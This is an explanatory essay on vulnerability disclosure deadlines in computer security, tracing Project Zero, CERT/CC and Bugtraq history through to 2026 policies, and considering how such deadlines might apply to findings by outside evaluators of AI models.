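# Disclosure deadlines in computer security as a model for publishing AI safety findings

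## What is a disclosure deadline, and what counts as a finding about an AI model?

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the person who found a security flaw will publish it, whether or not the product's maker has fixed it. The date is set on the day the maker receives a private report of the flaw. Security researchers adopted these deadlines to give software companies time to fix flaws without letting them keep flaws quiet indefinitely. The best-known example is the 90-day rule of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Outsiders now test artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, and some of them want similar deadlines for their findings.

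On 1 September 2025 Brendon Tiszka, a researcher at Project Zero, privately reported a bug in WhatsApp for Android to Meta. WhatsApp normally downloads files from strangers only after the user does something, such as opening the group chat where the files arrive. Tiszka found that an attacker could create a group, add the victim and one of the victim's contacts, make the contact an administrator and send an image. The victim's phone would then download the image without any action by the victim. The attacker had to know or guess the contact, and people who had switched off automatic downloads were safe. The report ended with Project Zero's standard notice that the bug was "subject to a 90-day disclosure deadline" and gave the date as 30 November 2025 (Tiszka, 2025).

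Meta had no fix ready by that day, and Project Zero made the report public. According to Neowin's *WhatsApp has a big security issue, and Google has exposed it*, Tiszka confirmed on 4 December that Meta had made a partial fix on its servers and was still working on a complete one. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* dates the complete fix to 27 January 2026, 148 days after Project Zero reported the bug to Meta. Neowin's *Meta has fixed the WhatsApp security bug discovered by Google* notes that the fix came a couple of days after the first news story. One case cannot show whether the publicity sped up the fix.

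Security researchers have standard terms for such a case. The flaw is a vulnerability, a defect in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. Tiszka was the finder and Meta was the vendor, the company or project that makes the product and can fix it. The fix is a patch. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds the deployer, who has to install the patch, and the coordinator, a third party that helps the others deal with one another. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has acted as a coordinator since 1988.) Tiszka needed no coordinator because Meta is easy to reach, but a finder may want one when a vendor does not answer or when dozens of vendors ship the same faulty component. The 90 days between the private report and publication were the embargo. The patch gap is the time between the release of a patch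 and its installation by users. There was no patch gap in this case because Meta made the repair on its own servers and users had nothing to install.

### Three ways to handle a flaw

Someone who finds a vulnerability may do nothing about it, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes that as a perfectly reasonable choice in many situations. A finder who wants to act has three basic options. They can publish all the details at once (full disclosure), tell the vendor and keep quiet until the vendor agrees to publication (an open-ended embargo), or tell the vendor and keep quiet until a set deadline (an embargo with a deadline).

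Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, uses two of the three. When outsiders find security holes in its products, it says it supports their right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing "until you have received written confirmation from us", a request that gives no end date. When Anthropic finds holes in another organisation's products, it sets deadlines.

Full disclosure leaves the finder free to speak but gives the vendor no warning. Users learn of the danger at once but have no patch, and attackers get instructions. An open-ended embargo gives the vendor unlimited time and requires the finder to stay silent throughout. Users may stay exposed for years without knowing it, and attackers can keep using any flaw they have found themselves. A deadline requires the finder to stay silent only for a known time, which the vendor cannot extend. Users can expect either a patch or a warning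 by a certain date. The deadline limits how long attackers can secretly use a flaw they have found, but it also gives them the details of any flaw the vendor has not fixed.

How one ranks the options depends mostly on the rate of rediscovery, meaning how often someone else independently finds the same flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) argued that if only the vendor and the finder know of a flaw, the vendor can repair it without urgency, but if attackers are finding the same flaws, every week of embargo leaves users exposed. Those who want the vendor to choose the date argue that publishing before a patch exists alerts attackers who did not know of the flaw, exposing users for no good reason. Government agencies have moved some way towards Project Zero's position. In their guidance for software suppliers, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*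 (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the flaw independently. They also warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

Telling the vendor first and the public later is usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or CVD. Project Zero has reserved the term for arrangements in which the vendor sets the date, and contrasts its own deadlines with them. CERT/CC, which sets a fixed date itself, uses the term for the whole process of gathering, sharing and publishing reports. The wider sense is more convenient because "open-ended embargo" and "disclosure deadline" can then mark the important difference, whether the publication date is fixed in advance.

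### The parts of a deadline policy

A deadline policy has to specify what starts the disclosure period, how long it lasts, what ends it early or extends it, and what the finder publishes.

The disclosure period usually starts with the first report to the vendor. If it started only when the vendor acknowledged the report, a vendor could keep it from starting by never replying. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which apply to reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator if a vendor stays silent for 15 days, and still publishes when the original period ends.

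Deadlines in current policies range from 30 to 120 days. Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days for all flaws, whether or not a patch is available. The security firm VulnCheck allows 120 days. Project Zero allows 90 days but will reduce this to 30 by January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

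Several events can bring the date forward. The most common is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, in which case both Anthropic and VulnCheck cut the period to seven days. Another is the release of a patch, because attackers study patches to learn what was wrong with the old code. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any published patch as a public disclosure. VulnCheck may also drop the timetable if the vendor says it does not intend to fix the flaw, since keeping it secret then has no purpose.

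The policies differ on extensions. VulnCheck grants none. Anthropic may add 14 days if the vendor asks and is making progress, and it reserves the right to move dates in unusual circumstances. CERT/CC may publish later when, for instance, a repair requires a change to an established technical standard. How seriously vendors take a deadline depends on how the finder uses this discretion. *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was giving vendors 30 extra days on serious flaws that had already passed its current 90-day limit. A vendor that has seen this happen may reasonably expect the next deadline to be negotiable.

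A finder can publish a flaw in stages. The least sensitive information is that the flaw exists, which Google Project Zero now makes public while the embargo is still running. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists nine flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027, but doesn't describe them. A technical description comes next, followed by the exploit, which is working code that demonstrates an attack. Under Anthropic's rules, if it reports a serious flaw on 4 January 2027 and the vendor does nothing, it aims to share details publicly on 3 February. If the vendor releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but would generally hold back the full technical details until 19 February so that users have time to install the patch.

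### Developers, evaluators and models that outsiders cannot reach

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are their developers and correspond to vendors in computer security. The finder's counterpart is the outside evaluator, a person or organisation that the developer does not employ and that tests its models or examines its safety practices.

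Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* places evaluations on a scale, with grey areas, from the developer's own staff through contractors to researchers who have no contract with the developer. A contractor may see a model before the public does, and in return accepts the contract's terms on publication. In embedded evaluation, evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Researchers without a contract can publish freely but can usually test only the public product. They may also risk a lawsuit or a closed account unless the developer offers safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules.

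Anyone can install WhatsApp and look for its flaws, but outsiders may not have access to a frontier model. Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and may decide never to release a model. Anthropic (2026) says it began using an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. In May, partner organisations in the Project Glasswing programme were also using Mythos, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had just relaxed a rule requiring them to keep their findings inside the programme.

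An AI model can affect people who have no access to it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used the Mythos snapshot and other Claude models to report 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew that 629 of them had patches. Each report made work for a maintainer, and some of that work began when hardly anyone outside Anthropic could examine the model behind the reports.

### Four kinds of finding

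What outsiders learn about AI falls into four kinds, and they differ in what a developer could do with a period of silence.

(a) *A security hole in an AI product.* This is an ordinary vulnerability in the software in or around a model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a 2023 case of remote code execution through a language model, which let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine. It also lists holes in TensorFlow and PyTorch, software libraries used to build models. A programmer can correct such code and send out a patch.

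(b) *A harmful or unintended behaviour of a model.* The model does something its developer did not intend, though nobody has broken in and there may be no error in the code. Cattell and colleagues call this a flaw, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. One of their examples is a model that an independent auditor found free of demographic bias, but that later proves biased against a group the auditor never examined. A single bad answer is seldom a finding, because people expect models to make mistakes. For example, a repeatable method of getting spam past a filter is worth reporting, but the vendor learns little from one missed message.

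(c) A *measured dangerous capability* is a finding about how well a model, working as its developer intended, does something that could cause harm. In a test of its own model, Anthropic put Claude in a simulated computer with the code of open-source projects and standard analysis tools, and reported more than 500 confirmed high-severity vulnerabilities. An outside evaluator who got such a result from an unreleased model would have information that both defenders and attackers would want. The developer can't remove such a skill with a patch, as it could a bug, but it can train the model to refuse certain requests or limit who may use it.

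(d) *Evidence about a developer's safety practices or its internal use of a model.* One example is the month Anthropic began using its Mythos snapshot, though the company published that information itself. In a hypothetical case, an embedded evaluator might learn that a developer had given a new model access to its internal systems before completing its own safety tests. This would be of little use to an attacker but very useful to regulators, customers and the public. The developer would have a motive to keep it secret that has nothing to do with protecting users. It might also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or details of its defences, and might ask for redaction, the removal of particular information from a report before publication.

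Under a software disclosure deadline, the finder keeps a flaw secret while the vendor makes a patch, then publishes it because users need to know and attackers may know already. Longpre and Appel want to apply part of this arrangement to AI, with a central body that would set confidentiality periods for sensitive flaws. Their proposal mainly concerns systems that outsiders can already use. It is harder to say whether a fixed end to confidentiality could work for each of the four kinds of finding, and for models that outsiders can reach only with the developer's permission. That depends first on why software disclosure needed a deadline.

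## Why did security researchers stop letting vendors choose the publication date?

In the late 1980s, someone who found a flaw usually told the vendor privately and waited. In November 1988, a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. The worm infected several thousand computers through known vulnerabilities and weak passwords, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, and the US government responded by funding CERT, now CERT/CC, which became an official place to report flaws. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that CERT in its early years checked the reports it received, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. CERT set no deadline for publication, so the details could stay secret indefinitely.

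System administrators, who had to defend the computers in the meantime, set up their own private channels. Neil Gorsuch (1989), in *Security mailing list*, described one he ran for users of Unix, an operating system then common in universities. He wanted to warn administrators of serious dangers before these became common knowledge, and most messages explained a particular hole and how to close it. The typical member ran computers at a large university or company, or handled security for a large vendor. Gorsuch checked applicants against the network's public registries. He did not accept a message from a workstation's administrator account as proof of identity, because workstations were so easy to break into. He thought the list was an excellent compromise between secrecy and spreading "cracking" methods to the world. However, administrators he had not admitted did not receive its warnings,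 and the list set no deadline for vendors.

### Bugtraq and full disclosure

In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list that anyone could join. In *FROM THE MODERATOR*, Chasin (1994) reminded subscribers that the list was for detailed discussion of Unix security holes, including how to exploit and fix them, and not for breaking into systems. Anyone who found a hole could post it there without the vendor's agreement. This practice, called full disclosure, became a movement.

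Some early supporters of detailed disclosure were administrators who found CERT's public advisories too short on detail to be useful. Carl Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, agreed with another Bugtraq subscriber that a typical advisory only named a faulty program and listed the vendors that had patches. Many versions of Unix shared old code, so an administrator whose version was not listed could not tell whether it had the same flaw. Corey preferred advisories that explained how to reproduce the problem, because readers could then test their own machines and sometimes repair them without waiting for anyone else.

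He also believed that publicity made vendors hurry. His example was a hole in sendmail, a program that carries email between computers. He wrote that people had known about the hole for a long time and that it had survived many versions, but that an update came very quickly after several people posted instructions for exploiting it. Corey gave no dates, and one user's recollection is not enough to establish how long the repair would otherwise have taken.

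Schneier's charges against vendors are broader but have the same weakness. He wrote that many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for years, that vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and that some researchers faced smear campaigns, but he named no vendor and gave no dates. His account of the vendors' incentives is more convincing. Because CERT published nothing until a fix existed, a vendor that did nothing suffered no embarrassment, and repairing the product cost more than keeping quiet. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq after Chasin, made a similar argument in an October 2000 interview archived at the University of Fribourg. He said that software companies exist to make money and would take security seriously only when their customers did.

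Researchers who found flaws also had their own interests in publishing them. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, traces how hackers of the 1990s used open publication to establish themselves as employable security experts. Schneier, a defender of full disclosure, admitted that publishing a flaw was often a "publicity play", but added that a selfish motive does not make the information wrong.

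### The first timetables

Vendors whose flaws appeared on Bugtraq complained that nobody had given them a chance to respond, or that the finder had broken an unwritten rule about giving notice. On 12 June 2000, a hacker known as rain forest puppy (2000) answered them by writing the rules down in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*. He promised to follow them in all his future disclosures and invited others to copy them. Under this first version, a vendor had two days to make contact, and the finder then waited five days before publishing.

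More than 400 suggestions came in, and a second version followed on 17 October. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) gave the vendor five working days to reply, counted on the finder's calendar. After that, the vendor had to send an update at least once every five working days, and the finder could publish if the vendor fell silent. Rain forest puppy wrote that nobody expected a repair in five days, and that a vendor that kept in touch should get whatever time it needed "within fair reason". If the flaw was published, he wanted all the details released at once, because in his experience a vague alert only set other researchers looking for the same flaw, and they might not follow any policy.

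RFPolicy limited how long a vendor could go without replying but set no deadline for a fix. That made sense for researchers whose main problem was vendors that never answered, but a vendor could reply every week without fixing anything, leaving the researcher to judge when it was fair to publish.

CERT/CC limited the time vendors had for repairs. On 3 October 2000, Shawn Hernan announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000), that CERT/CC would apply a 45-day deadline from 9 October, and it still has that deadline. The policy allowed exceptions, such as for flaws that attackers were already using or for especially serious or trivial threats, and CERT/CC would negotiate other dates with vendors when required. Luening's news report, *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (2000), made the rule sound harsher than that. Hernan presented it as a middle way,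 and told ZDNet that the industry "is moving away from polar extremes" (*CERT to disclose software flaws*, 2000).

CERT/CC also still refused to publish exploits, as Government Technology reported. It had a weaker answer to Schneier's objection that paying subscribers received the information immediately, which created a privileged group of insiders during the 45 days.

CERT/CC's change of mind is probably the best evidence from before 2001 that open-ended embargoes had worked badly. CERT/CC had run them for more than ten years and knew how vendors behaved, and it had less to gain from publicity than an individual hacker did. However, Hernan's announcement gave no figures on how long vendors had been taking.

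### Culp against Schneier

In 2001 five worms, Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda, spread through computers running Windows, Linux and Solaris. Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. In October that year, his essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) put part of the blame on the people who had published the flaws the worms exploited.

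Culp used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to how people would use them. His best evidence was that the worms' authors had copied such instructions. All five worms exploited flaws for which instructions were widely available, and they used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical exploit code. He conceded that skilled people could still write worms without this help, but he thought it indefensible to give novices the means.

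He then went through the benefits that supporters of full disclosure claimed:

- Administrators do not need exploit details to protect their networks. They need the patch or a workaround, just as a person with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause headaches.
- Publication does not frighten users into acting. Vendors had released patches for these flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed them.
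- Pressure on vendors can backfire. If openness about a flaw always leads to attacks, vendors will become less open in order to protect their customers.

Culp wanted finders to report a flaw privately and work with the vendor while it made a patch. Afterwards, he wanted them to publish which products the flaw affected, what an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He set no limit on how long the vendor might take.

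His evidence was not really relevant to that last point. The worms exploited flaws that vendors had already fixed, so they showed the danger of publishing exploit code when users are slow to install patches. They could not show what happens when a finder publishes before a patch exists, or whether vendors need a deadline. CERT/CC already met his main objection by withholding exploits, and it still set a deadline.

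Schneier replied on 15 November, asking readers to imagine a graph of the danger from a single vulnerability over time. The line stays low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as researchers and attackers learn of it, and rises again when somebody announces it. It rises by orders of magnitude when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the flaw. A patch lowers the line, but never to zero, because many people do not install patches. Schneier called the area under the line the "Window of Exposure" and thought both sides wanted to minimize it. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the line low, while supporters of full disclosure accept a temporary rise because they hope public pressure will make the vendor bring it down sooner.

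Which approach leaves the smaller area depends on the rate of rediscovery and on how quickly vendors work without public scrutiny. Schneier argued that attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the vendor did. He also claimed that full disclosure had, in about eight years, turned an industry that belittled vulnerabilities into one that fixed them as fast as it could. He offered no measurements for either claim. The internet had also grown a great deal over those years, which alone might have led vendors to take security more seriously.

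He had a better argument for publishing details. A vendor can dismiss a vague report as unreal and a technical report without code as merely theoretical, and only working code lets outsiders check that a patch has closed the hole. His example was Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but did not publish it because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and customers had no way to judge who was right. Ferguson kept quiet because of the law rather than an embargo, but the case shows what a vendor can say when a finder can't publish.

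Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier answered that there actually was a fire, since programmers create vulnerabilities, which exist whether or not anyone mentions them. But he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, such as air traffic control. Schneier was the best-known defender of full disclosure, but he favoured a deadline. He thought the finder should tell the vendor that publication would follow in a few weeks, "and then stick to that promise". The two men still disagreed about whether publication should require the vendor's consent, and Schneier thought that vendors would not act without pressure until the law made them liable for faulty products.

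### "Responsible" disclosure without a date

Microsoft announced a coalition to make Culp's position an industry standard at a forum in Mountain View in early November 2001. Schneier reported that the company was proposing a 30-day period of secrecy. The plan drew plenty of criticism and some praise, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Grand Security Plan* (2001). Eight months later, Morgenstern and Parker, who wanted more consensus on disclosure, called the coalition "a black hole" in *The Realities of Disclosure* (2002).

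*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) was a more detailed proposal. Steve Christey of the research organisation MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. They used "responsible" to mean following a formal, repeatable process. In *it's all about timing*, Christey (2002) acknowledged that much of the draft came from RFPolicy, but he thought RFPolicy had concentrated on the researcher. The new draft also gave vendors duties, such as making reporting easy and accepting reports from people who were not their customers.

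Christey and Wysopal gave several reasons why a vendor might not respond. Some feared bad publicity and either ignored reports or fixed flaws secretly. Others lacked the technical skill to understand the reports. Many had nobody to receive them. In 2002 most vendors had no established process for responding to security reports, and often no email address for them, according to an account of that year in the University of Fribourg archive. Some of what finders took for stalling must have been disorganisation. A deadline gives a disorganised vendor a reason to set up a process, but a few weeks may be too short for a vendor that has no process yet.

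Morgenstern and Parker wrote that the draft was "only tepidly received", but its term "responsible disclosure" caught on more than its rules did. Over the following years, vendors used the term to mean that the finder waits until the patch is ready, which made anyone who set a publication date sound irresponsible.

### Deadlines return in 2010

The argument resumed in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published a flaw in the Windows Help Centre five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Attackers soon began to use it. Ormandy said he had spent those days trying to get Microsoft to agree to a fix within 60 days. Microsoft said it had told him it needed until the end of the week to work out a schedule.

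On 20 July Ormandy and six colleagues wrote on Google's security blog that vendors were invoking responsible disclosure to put off repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, and that attackers often rediscovered the flaws in the meantime. They suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software, after which the finder could publish. They accepted that some flaws would take longer to fix, and said they wanted researchers to hold Google to the same standard.

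Two days later Microsoft replaced the word "responsible" with the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The old word had turned discussions about timing into quarrels about who was behaving badly. With the new term, Microsoft accepted that details might have to be published before a patch if attacks were under way, preferably by the finder and vendor together. It did not accept a fixed deadline, which is why Project Zero uses the new term narrowly.

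The Zero Day Initiative adopted a deadline on 4 August. The security company TippingPoint had set up this programme in 2005 to buy vulnerabilities from independent finders and pass them on to vendors, while protecting its own customers with filters. Vendors would now have six months, with extensions in some cases, before the programme published a limited description of the flaw and advice on how users could protect themselves. It later cut the period to 120 days. The programme had a commercial interest in finding flaws, but unlike earlier critics of vendors, it kept a public list of reports awaiting a patch, with the vendor's name and the date of each report. Some of these reports were more than a year old when it announced the deadline. The list is the clearest record of delay from this period, although it doesn't show whether a vendor was neglecting a simple repair or struggling with a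 hard one.

### Project Zero and the quarrel of January 2015

Google announced Project Zero on 15 July 2014. Chris Evans, who had co-written the 2010 post, led the team, which gave vendors 90 days instead of the 60 that post had suggested. Project Zero attributes the deadline to its researchers' experience of letting vendors set the timetable for over a decade, during which many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The researchers had hoped that vendors would get better at sorting reports and at developing, testing and releasing patches, but did not see that happen. They wanted a deadline that was ambitious but realistic.

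The team lists no cases or dates to support this account, and it was defending its own policy. But its members were describing reports they had sent themselves, which makes their testimony stronger than Schneier's general complaint of 2001.

Microsoft soon tested whether the 90 days were firm. On 13 October 2014 Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let someone who could already run programs on a computer gain an administrator's powers, and set a deadline of 11 January 2015. Microsoft first planned to release its patch in February and asked whether this would be a problem. Project Zero answered that the deadline was the same for all vendors and all types of bug. Microsoft then brought the patch forward to 13 January, the date of its regular monthly release, and asked Google to hold back the details until then. Google published them on 11 January.

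Chris Betz, who then ran the Microsoft Security Response Center, objected the same day. He wrote that Google's decision felt less like principle than like an attempt to catch Microsoft out, and that customers might suffer for it. He defended Microsoft's pace partly on technical grounds, since engineers have to investigate a report, look for related problems, and test the repair on every supported version of the product and against the other software that customers run. Microsoft had also released most of its patches on a fixed day each month since 2003, so that companies could plan to test and install them. An early patch would upset those plans, and a faulty one would lead customers to delay installing the next. Schneier had similarly excused administrators in 2001 for falling behind, because there were too many patches and many were "sloppily written and poorly tested".

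Betz also claimed that attackers exploit almost none of the flaws that finders report privately before a fix is available. If so, two more days of silence would have put users at almost no extra risk. Project Zero assumed the opposite in its argument from rediscovery. Neither side could prove its claim, because attackers have every reason to hide the flaws they find.

The dispute between Google and Microsoft is a poor example of stalling, because Microsoft had a patch ready and had already brought it forward by a month. Google's best argument was that a vendor that gets one exception will ask for another, and that smaller vendors would resent special treatment for Microsoft. But publishing on 11 January put no further pressure on Microsoft to finish the patch, and it gave attackers two days to exploit a flaw that users could not yet fix. On 13 February 2015, Google's Project Zero began allowing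 extensions for vendors that commit to releasing a patch within 14 days after the deadline. It cited an unnamed vendor whose monthly release fell two days too late. Under the new rule, Microsoft would have had until 25 January.

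## How do fixed deadlines work, and why are they being shortened?

Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline since 2014, but it has repeatedly changed the rules around it. Most of the changes concerned whether the 90 days should also cover the time users take to install a patch, since a patch protects nobody until they do. In November 2026 the team announced that it will drop the 90-day deadline because it thinks AI has made long embargoes too risky.

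### From 90 days to "Full X"

At first Project Zero published a flaw once the vendor had fixed it, or after 90 days if the vendor had not. Google (2015) applied this rule to the rest of the company and introduced a 14-day grace period. To qualify, a vendor had to name a release date before the original deadline expired, so the grace period helped only those with a patch almost ready. Google also moved any deadline that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day.

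Under the early rule, Project Zero could publish a flaw's details as soon as the vendor patched it, for example after 20 days, when few users had installed the patch. From 1 January 2020 the team waited until day 90 regardless of when the patch came out, unless the vendor agreed to publish sooner. Willis (2020), who announced the change, expected vendors who worried about slow installation to patch faster, since their users would then have more time to install the patch before the details came out. He also wanted more thorough patches, because some vendors were "papering over the cracks" and attackers could revive an old exploit with small changes. If a patch was incomplete, Project Zero would add the new details to the existing report, even if it was already public, without granting a new deadline.

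A year after the change, Willis (2021) wrote that the team had seen no significant shift in how long patches took, and that vendors were still unhappy about publication before most users had updated. He thought vendors had not understood that the 90 days were meant to include installation. The next version of the policy, called 90+30, made this explicit. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero held back the technical details for another 30 days. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published the details at once. If the vendor used the grace period, Project Zero subtracted those days from the 30.

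Willis regarded 90+30 as a concession because it made security teams wait longer for technical details, which they use to check that a patch works, detect attacks and decide which patches to install first. He thought an immediate cut to 60+30 would be too abrupt, but expected to move to 84+28 in 2022, partly because deadlines divisible by seven seldom fall on weekends. The move to 84+28 never happened, and 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

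In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing early notices within about a week of each report. Willis explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. For example, a chip maker may patch a driver, but phone makers must then add the patch to their own software before users can install it. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with these third parties because it has seen leaks and slower patches when it did. With the notice, they at least know to expect a patch.

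The notice also draws attention to vendors who have nothing to pass on. By November 2025 Google was in a public dispute with the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling audio and video, over bugs that Google's AI had found. PiunikaWeb (2025) described the issue as whether a large company should use its tools to put pressure on an unpaid project. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the pressure on vendors but feared that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He added that Google is not a neutral finder, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Google does list its own products. On 3 November 2026, five of the six overdue reports on Project Zero's list were about Android or Google's Pixel phones.

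The latest policy is the simplest. On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced "Full X", under which Project Zero publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, fixed or not. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The policy drops the 30 days for installation and the grace period. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but this will no longer affect the publication date.

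### The same bug under each rule

Suppose Project Zero reports a bug on 1 March 2026. The table shows when it would publish the technical details if the vendor never released a patch, released one on 10 April (day 40), or asked for the grace period and released one on 10 June (day 101).

| Rule | No patch | Patch on 10 April | Patch on 10 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or fix (2015–2019) | 30 May | 10 April or later, at the researcher's discretion | Some time after 10 June |
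| Full 90 (2020) | 30 May | 30 May | 10 June |
| 90+30 (2021–2026) | 30 May | 10 May | 29 June |
| Full 90 (from November 2026) | 30 May | 30 May | 30 May |
| Full 60 (from February 2027) | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
| Full 30 (from January 2028) | 31 March | 31 March | 31 March |

Under 90+30, a patch within the grace period always led to publication by 29 June, which is day 120. (30 May 2026 is a Saturday, so the 2015 rule on weekends would have moved that deadline to Monday 1 June. Project Zero's public list no longer seems to make this adjustment, since it gives one deadline as Christmas Day.)

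Full 90 gives vendors a reason to finish patches early, while 90+30 gives users more time to install late ones. If a vendor releases a patch on 10 April, users have 50 days to install it before the details come out under Full 90, but only 30 days under 90+30. If the patch is released on 29 May, they have one day under Full 90 and 30 days under 90+30.

Full 30 will be far stricter than either. From 2028, a vendor and its users will have 30 days in total to write and install a patch, compared with up to 120 under 90+30. A vendor that released its patch on 10 April would be ten days late, and the technical details would already be public.

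### Exceptions

Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw against users. Between 2021 and 2026, vendors could ask for three more days in such cases. The team may also publish early if someone else has made the details public or the vendor asks it to.

Another exception covered vendors who refused to fix a flaw. Under the 90+30 rules, Google Project Zero published the technical details with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Project Zero reasoned that if the vendor did not think the bug was worth fixing, there was no security reason to keep it secret. This made it risky for vendors to dismiss a report carelessly, and the team says they now assess its reports much better. Silvanovich did not list refusal among the exceptions to Full X, so Project Zero may now wait until the deadline in these cases unless the vendor agrees to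 publish sooner.

Extensions beyond the grace period are rare. By July 2025 Project Zero had granted them for 10 of 2,103 reports, and it publishes the list:

- Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, stayed under embargo for 216 days.
- Four flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, which could let an attacker take over a phone's modem from the internet, had between 136 and 174 days.
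- A flaw in the core of Apple's operating systems had 145 days.
- Four flaws that attackers were already exploiting had a seven-day deadline. A Windows flaw got 23 days and three found in October 2020 got 98 to 101.

These ten reports came from five decisions, which probably explains why Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now reports only five exceptions in 12 years. The policy reserves exceptions for cases where publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could help prevent. Silvanovich says the team will continue to make them, for example for hardware.

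Five exceptions in 12 years are too few for a vendor to count on getting one. But one of them extended a 7-day deadline to about 100 days, and the list gives no reason for it. So even Project Zero does not treat its shortest deadline as absolute.

### Why shorten the deadline now?

Silvanovich blames large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind systems such as Claude and ChatGPT, for three changes.

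LLMs help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during the embargo. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also gives this reason for the company's shorter deadlines, and adds that the company is seeing more of this rediscovery as models improve. Neither Silvanovich nor Anthropic published a rediscovery rate.

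According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company's programme for rewarding people who report bugs now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023. But duplicates would rise anyway if the total number of reports rose, and people who report bugs to Google aren't necessarily looking where attackers look. There is more direct evidence that separate groups find the same flaws from PHP, the programming language behind many websites. According to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one.

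Some of the people who receive reports have reached the same conclusion. Valsorda (2026) argues that embargoes matter much less than they used to because attackers can ask their own LLM to find a flaw instead of waiting for someone to publish it. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, said in May 2026 that the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree that embargoes were pointless for flaws others could easily find.

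Working out a flaw from its patch used to take attackers time and skill. Silvanovich now thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch is released. If so, withholding the details for 30 days mainly keeps them from defenders and may give users a false sense of safety.

Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. On 3 November 2026 it had 44 open reports that had not reached their deadlines, 33 of them with Apple. Under 90+30, the team had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed, often after several exchanges, and on whether the grace period applied, which was becoming unmanageable. A fixed date needs no negotiation, and software can apply it automatically.

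Only the argument from rediscovery directly supports a shorter embargo. If attackers can read patches immediately, that is a reason to drop the 30 days for installation, but not to give vendors less time to write the patch. Volume isn't a reason to give them less time either, since Project Zero could have automated a fixed 90-day deadline just as easily. The case for the planned cuts to 60 and 30 days therefore depends on how often attackers now find the same flaws, and on whether vendors can work faster.

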